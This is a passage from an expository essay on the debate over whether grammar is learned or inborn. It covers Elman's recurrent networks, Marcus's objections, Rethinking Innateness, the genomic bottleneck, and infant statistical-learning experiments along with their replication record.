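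Elman argued that a short memory hides complicated sentence structure from the network. A network that can only relate words within a span of three or four in effect learns from simple sentences and fragments, which are enough for it to learn which words are nouns and which are plural. These early distinctions then guide its later learning. Without them, the network can reach fairly good predictions through many different wrong generalisations. It may never correct these, because each training example changes the weights only slightly and the network keeps no record of past sentences to reconsider.

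Elman acknowledged that starting with partial data can also do harm. A network trained on the "1 only if they differ" rule without the case of two 1s will learn the simpler rule "1 if either is 1", and may be unable to change when the missing case is added. The idea was still appealing because it gave a long childhood a purpose. Elissa Newport had already proposed, under the slogan "less is more", that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can take in less at once.

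Douglas Rohde and David Plaut, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it. Their first report, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), covers 240 training runs on six versions of a similar language. One version, like Elman's, had only grammatical rules, while the others added restrictions based on meaning, so that only people could walk something and the thing they walked had to be a dog. The network began with simple sentences in half the runs, while in the other half, 75% of the sentences had relative clauses from the beginning.

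Starting with simple sentences didn't help in any of the six languages. Overall it made the results worse, particularly in the language most like Elman's. Rohde and Plaut eventually found one case in which it helped, but only after making every sentence complex and removing all dependencies, including agreement, between a relative clause and the rest of the sentence. Their networks' average cosine on the purely grammatical language was 0.929, compared with 0.852 for Elman's, measured in roughly the same way.

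Rohde and Plaut also tried settings close to Elman's, with a much higher learning rate and starting weights a thousand times smaller than their own. The networks that started with complex sentences still did better than those that started with simple ones, but both groups learned far less than with Rohde and Plaut's preferred settings. This suggests that the original failure was due more to Elman's network settings than to the order of the sentences. Rohde and Plaut argued that networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so the input doesn't need to be simplified to make this happen. Simplified input may even encourage representations that the network later has to rebuild.

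Rohde and Plaut didn't directly test the version with a growing memory in their 1997 experiments, but they said that preliminary results pointed to the same conclusion. They again rejected the need to start small in their 1999 article. Evidence on whether people benefit from starting small is inconclusive. Researchers have returned to the question of training order with small modern language models.

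After Rohde and Plaut's networks succeeded without any special help, the emergentists could no longer cite Elman's simulations as evidence that immaturity is necessary for learning grammar. But the result also helped them, because Elman's simulations had originally seemed to show that a general learner fails when it faces the full language, as Chomsky would have expected.

### Marcus's objection

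The psychologist Gary Marcus doubted that these networks had learned anything like a rule. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) distinguishes new combinations of familiar features, which fall within what he calls the training space, from inputs with a feature that never occurred in training, which fall outside it. Networks can often generalise within the training space. Marcus argued that Elman's networks can't generalise certain relations outside it, although people do so easily.

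He trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes made no strong prediction, depending on its random starting weights.

The learning rule explains this failure. The input unit for "blicket" was off throughout training, so its outgoing weights never changed. The rule also adjusts the weights into each output unit separately, so learning to predict "rose" after "a rose is a" doesn't train the "blicket" unit to turn on after "a blicket is a". Marcus concluded that a network could learn the pattern for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

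Marcus also pointed out that the agreement results only require the network to remember whether the subject was singular or plural, not which noun it was. That isn't enough to understand "Dweezil loved himself", where a listener has to connect "himself" with a particular person whose name may be new. He thought this takes operations on variables, such as copying whatever item fills a slot. He accepted that a network could carry out such operations, but it would then be a way of implementing rules in the brain rather than an alternative to them.

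Elman replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He agreed that a network can't respond properly to an entirely new input unit, but compared this to people's inability to see infrared light. The problem arises because the simulations give each word its own unit. Real words share sounds with other words, and children have had plenty of experience with those sounds before they meet a new word.

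The infrared comparison is not very convincing, because a person who hears "blicket" for the first time can easily perceive it. The point about shared sounds is better, since they could make a new word's input familiar. But the network would still have to learn to copy the word, and Marcus argued that some features will lie outside the training space whatever code the modeller chooses.

Elman thought it more important to ask whether networks can use a familiar word in a new position. He trained one on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. Early in training, the network hardly predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training steps it predicted "boy" there, because the word had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and other words for people, and had developed a similar hidden state. This is compatible with Marcus's objection,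 since the network had already been trained on "boy" both as an input and as a word to predict. The network did generalise usefully, but a result for one word in a tiny language doesn't show that networks do this reliably.

With further training, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman thought this was sensible because if a common word never appears in some position, the language may not allow it there, as in "she disappeared the ice". Marcus had found similar behaviour and considered it a fault. A network trained on "Mary" and "Susan" in the same contexts predicted both names equally after "John blickets". When he trained it on "John blickets Susan", the prediction for "Mary" declined, although nobody would conclude from that sentence that John can't blicket Mary. Both have a point. A word's absence from a position is evidence about the language if the word has had many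 chances to appear there, but these networks keep adjusting to the absence even when they are only being trained repeatedly on the same few sentences.

Elman also found that more varied data helped. He trained 22 networks for the same number of steps, each on a random sample of 20 to 5,000 sentences from a language that allowed 1,030. The networks with larger samples learned the grammar better, though they went through their samples fewer times. Most of the improvement came from increases among the smaller sample sizes. The networks with larger samples did better even on words that were no more frequent in those samples, because they had learned more about similar words.

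### Comparison with a current language model

Large language models are still trained mainly to predict the next item, though the items are now tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. Elman used squared error, whereas current models learn by increasing the probability they give to the token that actually comes next. Rohde and Plaut had already made essentially this change in 1997. Developers usually then train the models further, for example on conversations and on problems with answers that a computer can check, so prediction is no longer the only objective.

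The architecture has changed more. Recurrent networks were used for language for a long time, including by Tomas Mikolov and Ilya Sutskever, but most large models are now transformers. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token in the text it is processing. Its attention mechanism lets each position draw directly on earlier ones, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. To predict the verb after "boys who Mary chases", it can use "boys" directly, whereas Elman's network has to carry the plural through every word in between. During training, the error can also pass directly back to the earlier word.

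This matters for Marcus's objection. A transformer can complete "a blicket is a" because attention can copy an earlier token, and because "blicket" is split into pieces that also appeared in other words during training. Its success therefore doesn't show that Elman's network would have done the same with more data, since the design had to change too.

The network that Elman used in 1991 had 6,936 adjustable weights, by Rohde and Plaut's count. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion, nearly 60 million times as many. Elman's four training sets totaled about 178,000 words, which the network went through five times. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

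## The argument of Rethinking Innateness

Elman's networks showed that a general learner could get a good deal of grammar out of sentences. They couldn't show that children do the same, because a child's brain might already contain some grammar at birth. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman and five co-authors used biology to argue that it doesn't. The others were his San Diego colleague Elizabeth Bates, Mark Johnson and Annette Karmiloff-Smith in London, Domenico Parisi in Rome, and Kim Plunkett in Oxford. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

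1. What a person knows depends on a specific pattern of connections between neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. If detailed knowledge such as a grammar were inborn, the genes would have to fix such a pattern in advance.
3. In mammals the genes don't do this. They hold too little information, and the fine wiring of the cortex depends on the signals it receives.
4. So probably no higher-level knowledge is inborn, and genes must shape the mind less directly.

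*Rethinking Innateness* argues against representational nativism, its term for the claim that detailed knowledge is inborn as specific patterns of connections in the cortex. It concludes that this is "rarely, if ever, a tenable position", and suggests that this may be the book's most controversial claim. The argument depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. The book accepts that others might use different definitions, but calls for them to be equally explicit about how a brain could implement knowledge so defined.

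### Three ways to be inborn

The book distinguishes three levels at which genes can constrain development. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, gives examples of each in brains and in networks, including these:

| Level | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | connections between particular neurons | weights set by hand before training |
| Architecture | types of neuron, layers of the cortex, pathways from the eyes and ears | learning rule, number of units, feedback connections |
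| Timing | when cells divide, and when connections grow and die back | the order of the training data, changes in the learning rate |

Inborn representations are the most direct way to guarantee a behaviour, and some animals seem to have them. The worm *C. elegans* has exactly 959 body cells, and genetically identical worms have almost identical wiring, unlike human identical twins. The least direct way is to control the timing of development. If bone formation starts late, for example, some of the cells that would have formed a long bone have already gone into other tissues, and the bone ends up shorter.

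*Rethinking Innateness* also distinguishes the mechanism that produces an ability from the ability's content. Brain scans of chess masters show activity in particular areas at particular points in a game, yet nobody thinks evolution built an area for chess; practice produced the specialisation. According to the book, most specialised abilities in higher cognition probably develop similarly, from mechanisms that serve many domains.

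*Rethinking Innateness* rejects the blank-slate doctrine. The first page of its closing chapter states, "We are not empiricists", and the book later calls the blank-slate approach "doomed to failure". It objects to the word "innate" because people use it as if it explained how a behaviour develops.

The six were right to deny that they believed in a blank slate, but their disclaimer goes too far if it means that they took no side. Colombo (2017) points out in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* that empiricists now accept some inborn structure too, so accepting it doesn't set the six apart. The six also shared the empiricists' preference for general-purpose mechanisms, and Colombo cites Elman for the empiricist view of language learning.

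The six were arguing against views that people actually held. The linguist Stephen Crain had pointed out that "he" can't be the turtle in "He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza". He argued that children never get evidence for such a restriction and must be born knowing it. The six replied that knowledge this detailed would require genes to specify the cortex connection by connection. Steven Pinker had accepted something like this in 1994, when he wrote that what matters for language is the wiring of the brain's "microcircuitry".

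### Too few genes

*Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998), a short restatement of the book by the same six authors, compares about 100 trillion connections in the human brain with about a million genes, of which at most 20% to 30% help build the nervous system. The gene figure was far too high. Later counts found only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes the mismatch even larger.

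Information is a better measure than the number of genes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did the calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), though he drew a rather different conclusion from that of *Rethinking Innateness*. In a brain of 100 billion neurons, specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which can store two bits, so its capacity is about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list would need about 600,000 times that capacity.

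The arithmetic rules out a genome that lists every connection, but nativism doesn't require one. If an inborn grammar required a million specified connections at 37 bits each, they would take up 37 million bits, or about 0.6% of the genome. Bates and colleagues anticipated the objection that inborn knowledge might need only a small part of the brain's wiring, and answered it with experiments suggesting that signals reaching the cortex largely determine its fine connections. The argument therefore depends more on those experiments than on the arithmetic.

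### Rerouted vision, transplanted cortex and early brain injury

In the late 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, whose visual pathways are still growing. They cut the nerve fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. They also removed some of the usual targets of the fibres from the eyes. Some of those visual fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to light and formed a map of the visual field.

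A normal visual cortex also has groups of cells that respond best to lines at the same angle. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reported that the rewired auditory cortex had them too, though their layout was less orderly. In a companion experiment, ferrets rewired on one side of the brain learned to go to one place when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. When a light was visible only to the rewired side, they responded to it as a light.

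Other researchers moved the cortex instead of the signals, transplanting pieces from the visual area of fetal rats into the touch area of newborn rats. The touch area normally contains a cluster of cells for each whisker, and the transplanted tissue developed these clusters too. Bates and colleagues add that altering an infant rat's body surface alters the map of the body in its cortex. They also cite infant monkeys that had lost, on both sides of the brain, an area needed for recognising objects. In these monkeys, the system that normally tracks where things are took over object recognition.

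These impressive results make it hard to believe that genes wire one piece of cortex for sound and another for sight in full detail. But they are about sensory maps in animals that have no grammar, so a nativist could accept all of them and still think that language is different.

Damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere can permanently impair an adult's language, but infants with similar damage usually grow up with language in the normal range. The location of the injury matters at first. Children with damage to the left temporal lobe are slower to produce words and grammar, although their comprehension is not especially delayed. Bates and colleagues report that this difference is no longer detectable by age seven.

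*Rethinking Innateness* concluded that the left temporal lobe is not specialised for language at birth. It might initially be specialised for picking out fine perceptual detail, since damage there also affects how children perceive the details of visual patterns. Language would then usually develop in the left hemisphere because it needs this ability.

This explanation is plausible, but recovery alone doesn't establish it. If another region can take over language, the usual one isn't indispensable, though the replacement might have language-related biases of its own. Elissa Newport and colleagues reported in 2022 that young people who had a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth processed sentences in right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The brain can therefore reorganize after early injury, but not just any region seems able to take over language.

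### What is in place before experience

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that regions of cortex differ from the start in the kinds of computation they do best. Touch cortex transplanted into the visual area develops visual maps but keeps some of its original chemistry. The main visual area is also unusually dense, apparently from before any signals reach it. In their words, "The game is rigged from the beginning", although other arrangements remain possible if the usual one fails. This qualifies the later idea that the whole cortex runs a single learning algorithm.

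Later work has strengthened the case for early organisation. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove changed the distribution of a signalling protein, FGF8, in the brains of mouse embryos. Increasing it at its normal source, near the front, moved the boundaries between cortical areas towards the back. Adding a second source at the back could produce a partial duplicate of the whisker area. The experiment shows that molecular signals in the embryo help determine where cortical areas form, but not that they specify what the connections within an area will represent.

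Some functions also appear very early. When young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, already respond to particular places. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. Zador cites both as cases in which an inborn framework speeds up learning, though the animals still have to learn the particular places and faces. *Rethinking Innateness* is compatible with this view. It describes a model of how chicks learn to follow their mother, in which a rough inborn bias directs attention and a more general system does the learning.

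Another complication is that cells in the retina fire in waves before the eyes open, so a connection in the brain can depend on activity without depending on experience of the outside world. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated prenatal input developed an internal organisation resembling a newborn's visual system, even though the simulation had no genes to guide it. The result shows that learning before birth could produce much of what looks inborn, but not that real brains develop without genetic guidance. The transformers also had a designed architecture from the start.

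Colombo distinguishes two senses of "inborn". In the first, a trait develops in much the same way in many environments. In the second, psychology cannot explain the trait's origin. The ferret experiments count against an inborn auditory cortex in the first sense, because its function changed when its input did. They are less relevant to the second. A nativist could say that the animal never learned a representation, which instead grew by an ordinary biological process that required certain signals, as bones require calcium. *Rethinking Innateness* would have to show that this process was learning, and evidence that cortex depends on its input is not enough to show that.

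Karmiloff-Smith later moved further from both camps. Her paper *An Alternative to Domain-general or Domain-specific Frameworks for Theorizing about Human Evolution* (2015) rejects both frameworks and looks instead at how genes and environment interact throughout development. She had also helped develop neuroconstructivism. *Neuroconstructivism*, by Westermann, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, presents this approach as an extension of Jean Piaget's theory, in which children build increasingly complex representations through experience. The approach adds that the brain's physical development shapes which representations they can build.

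### Two replies to nativists

The closing chapter of *Rethinking Innateness* answers twelve arguments for inborn knowledge of language. The most concrete concerns a London family known as KE, many of whose members have severe speech and language difficulties. The disorder follows the inheritance pattern expected of a single dominant gene. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported in a letter to *Nature* that affected members had trouble with regular grammatical endings, as in "kissed" and "dogs", but could memorise irregular forms such as "went". Some press reports described this as a gene for grammar. Pinker cited the family as evidence that language has its own genetic basis, though he didn't believe in a single grammar gene.

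*Rethinking Innateness* re-examined the data. Gopnik had tested the past tense with only four items: "kissed", "walked", "went" and "was". Faraneh Vargha-Khadem's group at Great Ormond Street Hospital had studied the family since 1988 and published a much larger set of results in 1995. Affected members did worse than unaffected ones on 12 of 13 language tests and had difficulty with both regular and irregular forms. They also scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and non-verbal IQ. Many found it hard to copy movements of the mouth and tongue, and strangers could not understand some of them at all.

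This reply has held up well. In 2001 geneticists traced the disorder to a mutation in FOXP2, a gene that regulates other genes and that mice and songbirds also have. The gene matters for human speech, but it isn't a gene for regular verbs. The family's broad difficulties remove what had seemed the best example of a dedicated genetic basis for part of grammar, but they don't prove that no such basis exists.

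The reply about language universals is more speculative. Nativists argue that if unrelated languages share grammatical properties, those properties probably come from something inborn. *Rethinking Innateness* answers that a shared problem can also produce shared solutions. In Bates and colleagues' phrase, "That which is inevitable does not have to be innate". Soap bubbles, for example, are round because a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface, and neither the soap nor the child who blows the bubble contains a plan for a sphere.

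*Rethinking Innateness* applies this to language by treating grammar as a solution to a compression problem. Thoughts have many aspects at once, but a speaker has to express them as one sound after another. People everywhere share many experiences and have similar limits on memory and perception, so only a few kinds of grammar may work well. The book compares this with simulations of vision, in which networks that reconstruct three-dimensional objects from flat images often develop units that respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, without being programmed to.

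The vision example is good evidence that a problem can produce features that don't obviously resemble it, because researchers ran the networks and found the units. *Rethinking Innateness* had no comparable simulation for grammar, in which the known universals emerged from the need to communicate. Some grammatical facts also seem to do nothing for communication. Chomsky's example was "We expected Bill to like each other", which is ungrammatical although anyone can tell what it means. The book suggests that such oddities could come from architecture or timing, which is possible, but it doesn't explain this one. The argument shows that universals don't prove there is an inborn grammar, but it doesn't establish where they come from.

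### The genomic bottleneck

In 2019, Zador drew a much more nativist conclusion from the same mismatch between genes and connections, which he called a genomic bottleneck. Since the genome can't list the connections of a large brain, it must contain rules for making them. Even a very short rule can specify a huge network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

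Unlike Elman and his co-authors, Zador emphasises how much animals can do without learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador concludes that evolution accounts for most of what makes an animal successful, and the animal's own experience for only a small fraction.

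The argument of *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) has a gap. Even if the genome can't list a pattern of connections, it may contain a rule that produces the pattern, so detailed knowledge could be inborn after all. Zador agrees with the book that the genome doesn't directly encode representations, but whether it encodes a representation or a rule for building one matters little if the animal has the representation at birth.

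Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a short recipe could give a network useful abilities before training, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large network to recognise handwritten digits and small networks to serve as its genome. A small network took a ten-digit binary label for each of two units in the large one and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced the large network's weights. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the small networks that generated them had 1,973, 322 times fewer.

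In each round, the researchers trained the large network a little, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. After 500 rounds, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of new digits without further training. A network with random weights would get about 10%, and one trained in the usual way reached 98%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so performance depended on how the weights were arranged. With 1,038-fold compression, the untrained network still got 79% right.

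The method also worked on harder tasks. A network for sorting colour photographs into ten categories started at 76% accuracy after 92-fold compression, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. From its first game, a network for the video game BeamRider played almost as well as a trained one, even after 3,500-fold compression.

However, better initial performance did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks improved at the same rate as random ones that had reached the same level. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to forget the digits. Moving from photographs to house numbers worked much better. Starting with all nine layers of the photograph network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and compressed weights did as well as uncompressed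 ones. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with compressed weights, compared with 4.8 with uncompressed ones. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning down. The early layers seem to have contained features useful for many images, while the late ones were specific to the original task.

The experiment supports Zador's view that inborn knowledge could be stored compactly, and the transfer results fit the emergentists' preference for general starting points. It is far from showing that human genes contain a grammar. The networks were compressed by a factor of hundreds or thousands, whereas a full list of the brain's connections would need to shrink by a factor of several hundred thousand to fit in the genome. The training procedure also wrote what each large network had learned back into its "genome", which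 ordinary evolution can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic, although they think the overall effect resembles that of natural selection.

Researchers have since varied the method. The survey *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range of probable strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to recurrent networks that had to remember a string of 0s and 1s. One task was to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each network was a chain of identical modules, and the researchers added another whenever the network was ready to remember one more digit.

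Only the connections between neighbouring modules differed along the chain. With 80 units per module, each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so a chain long enough for 40 digits has more than 240,000 weights to train. When a small genome-like network generated those weights, the number of trainable values hardly grew with the length of the chain. With modules of fewer than 60 units, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones. The method exploits repetition, as evolution does when it duplicates a useful structure. It would be less helpful for knowledge with many arbitrary exceptions, such as a list of irregular verbs.

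Zador also argued that an artificial network's training has to stand in for both evolution and individual learning, because the network usually starts with random weights. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning". If he is right, the amount of data a network needs is not directly comparable with the amount a child hears.

### Development and the AI "scaling problem"

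*Rethinking Innateness* gives two reasons why humans have such a long childhood. It gives the environment more time to shape the brain, and it allows complex adult behaviour to develop from a small amount of genetic information. The book calls the second "Nature's solution to the AI 'scaling problem.'"

The scaling problem in *Rethinking Innateness* is how an organism gets from a simple beginning to a complex adult, and the book's answer is that it develops in stages. The book doesn't define the phrase, but the sentence before it describes the problem as getting complex behaviour "from a minimal specification (in the genes)". In the AI of the time, the scaling problem usually meant that methods which worked on small artificial tasks broke down on large realistic ones, an objection Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pressed against neural networks. A reader today could easily take the passage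 for an early version of the scaling hypothesis, but it does not predict that a network would become intelligent if somebody made it large enough.

*Rethinking Innateness* also suggests that some complex behaviours may be impossible to acquire without passing through developmental stages. Its best illustration was Elman's simulation of a network with a growing memory. Rohde and Plaut later found no need for starting small, which weakens this part of the book too, at least for grammar. Their result doesn't affect the more basic point that a small genome can build a large brain only through some process of development.

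### What the models could not do

*Rethinking Innateness* ends with a list of what its own models lacked. Most of them performed only one task. A network that learned past tenses usually learned nothing else about verbs, whereas a child learns the different parts of language together and alongside everything else. The book calls for models that can handle several tasks at once in a complex environment.

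Their networks were also passive, receiving whatever examples the researchers chose. Babies choose what to look at and often what to do next, and they learn some things because doing so helps them get something they want. The six did not expect networks to learn such basic goals. They thought the goals had evolved, and hoped simulations of evolution would help explain them.

Social life was also missing from the models. Children learn language from other people and come to understand that those people have thoughts of their own. The six doubted that an isolated network could model this, and pointed to early work on communities of networks.

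The models in *Rethinking Innateness* didn't cover planning, reasoning or theory-building. Karmiloff-Smith had already argued that connectionism was better at explaining how children master a task than what they do afterwards. Children who can already do something often go on to form a theory of how it works, which they can apply elsewhere. Elman and his co-authors saw no reason in principle why networks couldn't turn what they had learned from a task into this kind of explicit knowledge, but they had no model that did it.

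## Experiments on statistical learning in infants

In 1996, the year *Rethinking Innateness* appeared, three psychologists at the University of Rochester reported an experiment on infants that seemed to support the emergentists.

Babies have to find words in speech even though speakers rarely pause between them and no sound marks word boundaries in every language. Elman's network had picked up partial evidence of word boundaries from a stream of letters. *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) tested whether infants could find words from the order of syllables alone.

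### Two minutes of invented speech

In "pretty baby", the syllable "pre" is a good guide to what comes next, because "ty" often follows it. "Ty" is a poor guide, because many different words can follow "pretty". The transitional probability from one syllable to another measures this:

transitional probability from X to Y = number of times Y follows X ÷ number of times X occurs

Here is a short stream made from the invented words "bidaku", "padoti", "golabu" and "tupiro":

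bi da ku pa do ti go la bu bi da ku tu pi ro bi da ku go la bu pa do ti

"Bi" occurs three times and "da" follows it every time, so the transitional probability is 1. "Ku" also occurs three times, but "pa", "tu" and "go" follow it once each, so each of those transitions has a probability of 1/3. "Bu" occurs twice, with a different syllable after it each time, which gives 1/2. A learner that assumes a word ends wherever the probability drops will correctly put boundaries after "ku" and "bu". It will miss the boundary after "ro", because "ro" occurs only once and its transition to "bi" therefore has a probability of 1. A longer stream eliminates such coincidences.

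Saffran and colleagues repeated these four words 45 times each in random order, never using the same word twice in a row. The probability of each transition between syllables was 1 within a word and about 1/3 at a word boundary, since any of the three other words could follow. A speech synthesiser read the stream in a monotone for two minutes, with no pauses or stress.

Twenty-four eight-month-olds listened on their parents' laps. The parents wore headphones playing music so they couldn't influence their babies. Then a light began to blink on one side of the booth. When the baby turned towards it, a loudspeaker repeated a three-syllable string until the baby had looked away for two seconds or had looked at the light for 15 seconds in total. Looking time therefore measured how long the baby chose to listen.

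Some of the strings were words from the stream, and others used the same syllables in orders that had never occurred in it. Infants listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the new strings for 8.85 seconds. Babies who know something well often prefer something new, so the researchers concluded that the infants had recognised the words. Half of the infants had heard a different language, in which the words and new strings swapped roles, so the difference was not caused by some strings sounding more interesting than others.

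In a harder second experiment, another 24 infants heard a similar stream, and the researchers tested them on words and "part-words", which spanned the boundary between two words. For example, "pigola" came from "daropi" followed by "golatu". The infants had heard "pigola" during the two minutes, and it differed from a real word only in that "go" followed "pi" less reliably than syllables followed each other within a word. They still listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds) than to the words (6.77 seconds). In both experiments, a difference that large would occur less than one time in 25 if the infants had learned nothing.

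A simpler explanation was that infants remembered common strings without tracking any probabilities, since each word occurred 45 times but each part-word only about 15 times. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) removed this difference by making some words more common than others. Suppose two words occur 90 times each and two occur 45 times each. If one common word follows the other half the time, the part-word across that boundary also occurs 45 times, as often as a rare word, but its first transition has a probability of only 1/2. After three minutes of such speech, infants still distinguished the words from the part-words. This rules out a simple count of whole strings, though infants could have used some other measure of how strongly syllables go together.

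Later experiments suggest that the ability is present very early and is not limited to speech. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* (2009) reports brain recordings from two groups of 15 newborns, nearly all less than three days old, which showed that they were grouping syllables into word-like units. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations with other senses, kinds of material and species.

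### Patterns in new syllables

Transitional probabilities are useless for words a learner has never heard, because they are all zero. Gary Marcus, who had already argued that Elman's networks couldn't extend a pattern to new words, tested whether infants could. In Marcus and colleagues (1999), *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, babies listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", contained only new syllables. Sixteen infants took part in each of three experiments:

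| Patterns compared | Listening time, familiar pattern | Listening time, other pattern | Infants who listened longer to the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with stricter control of sounds | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment controlled for a possible shortcut. In the first, some training sentences went from a voiced consonant like "g", which uses the vocal cords, to an unvoiced one like "t" and back. The test sentence "wo fe wo" follows the same sequence, so an infant might have learned this pattern of sounds without learning anything about repetition. In the second experiment, all the training consonants were voiced, while the test sentences mixed voiced and unvoiced ones, as in "ba po ba", so training gave no clue about which kind should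 come first.

The third experiment compared AAB with ABB. Both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by listening for one. An infant who ignored the first syllable could still have done so, but Marcus and colleagues pointed out that such an infant would have failed the Rochester experiment, in which only the first transition distinguished a part-word from a word.

Marcus and colleagues also ran simulations with Elman's simple recurrent network, which couldn't distinguish the two kinds of test sentence, for the same reason that it had failed on "a blicket is a". They proposed that infants have two learning mechanisms, one for statistics and another for what they called algebraic rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third", which apply to any items. They left open whether the second mechanism was specific to language, and thought that even both mechanisms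 together were unlikely to be enough to learn a language.

### The connectionists' replies

Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a simulation. They first trained a network to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and then trained it on the infants' task. The network generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that a program had to compare the syllables and supply the correct answers during the first stage, so the training signal already contained the rule.

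James McClelland and David Plaut gave a broader reply to Marcus. They agreed that a network generalises to a new item only if that item activates some of the units it used during training. But these units don't have to be input units, because a network can learn similar hidden representations for different inputs. Infants may already represent whether a sound is the same as the last one, since the listening-time method depends on their noticing repetition. If they do, a statistical learner could use this information as easily as a rule learner could. It would only have to learn that ABB sentences go "different, same" and AAB sentences go "same, different".

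McClelland and Plaut also suggested that infants could recognise the pattern from loudness, without any abstraction. Syllables differ in loudness, so a training sentence and a test sentence might both go loud, soft, soft. Marcus and colleagues had controlled for features of consonants, but hadn't reported any check on loudness or other acoustic differences.

Marcus found none of these objections plausible. He accepted the point about overlap, but took it as a reason to reject such networks for tasks in which new items share nothing with old ones. Marcus and colleagues had also argued that even noticing a repetition requires a system to store one item and compare the next with it, which most networks of the time could not do. They did not oppose all neural networks, and cited one that represented variables explicitly.

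By this point the two sides were partly arguing about what counts as a rule. If a network learns or inherits a general ability to compare sounds, Marcus can call that ability algebraic and McClelland can call it a useful representation. But Elman's original network couldn't do the task without additional training or a different design.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes offered another explanation, based on a model that continues to learn during the test. It learns to connect the new syllables to the hidden units that represented the old ones, and so carries over what it learned about the order of the old syllables. Marcus and colleagues had anticipated this reply, arguing that the model needs examples of correct sentences in the new vocabulary, whereas half of the sentences in the infants' test broke the pattern and the infants weren't told which ones. McClelland and Plaut thought the model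 could handle this mixture, because learning would quickly make its representations of the new syllables resemble those of the old ones.

### How the findings have held up

All of these explanations depended on the infants' results being reliable. Infant experiments are usually small, and babies' attention wanders, so a single positive result is weak evidence.

*Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation* (Black and Bergmann, 2017) combined 68 results from 1,454 infants. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average listening times divided by how much those times vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The two experiments from 1996 had effects of 0.40 and 0.38. Seventeen later experiments with a similar design averaged 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.4. The average of all 68 results was 0.09, which was not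 reliably different from zero, though some of those experiments set transitional probabilities against other cues, such as stress.

An experiment with the typical sample of 22 infants has a 42% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and a 16% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21. Many experiments would therefore fail to detect the effect even if it is real.

More troublingly, the effect depended on the voice. It was 0.23 across the experiments with synthetic speech and −0.05 across those with natural speech. Black and Bergmann suggest that natural speech takes longer to process, so infants may still prefer what is familiar when the test begins. If some babies prefer new strings and others prefer familiar ones, the average can be close to zero even though all of them have learned something. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers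 can count a difference in either direction as learning. According to the plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a large study of this problem, what determines infants' preferences is still poorly understood.

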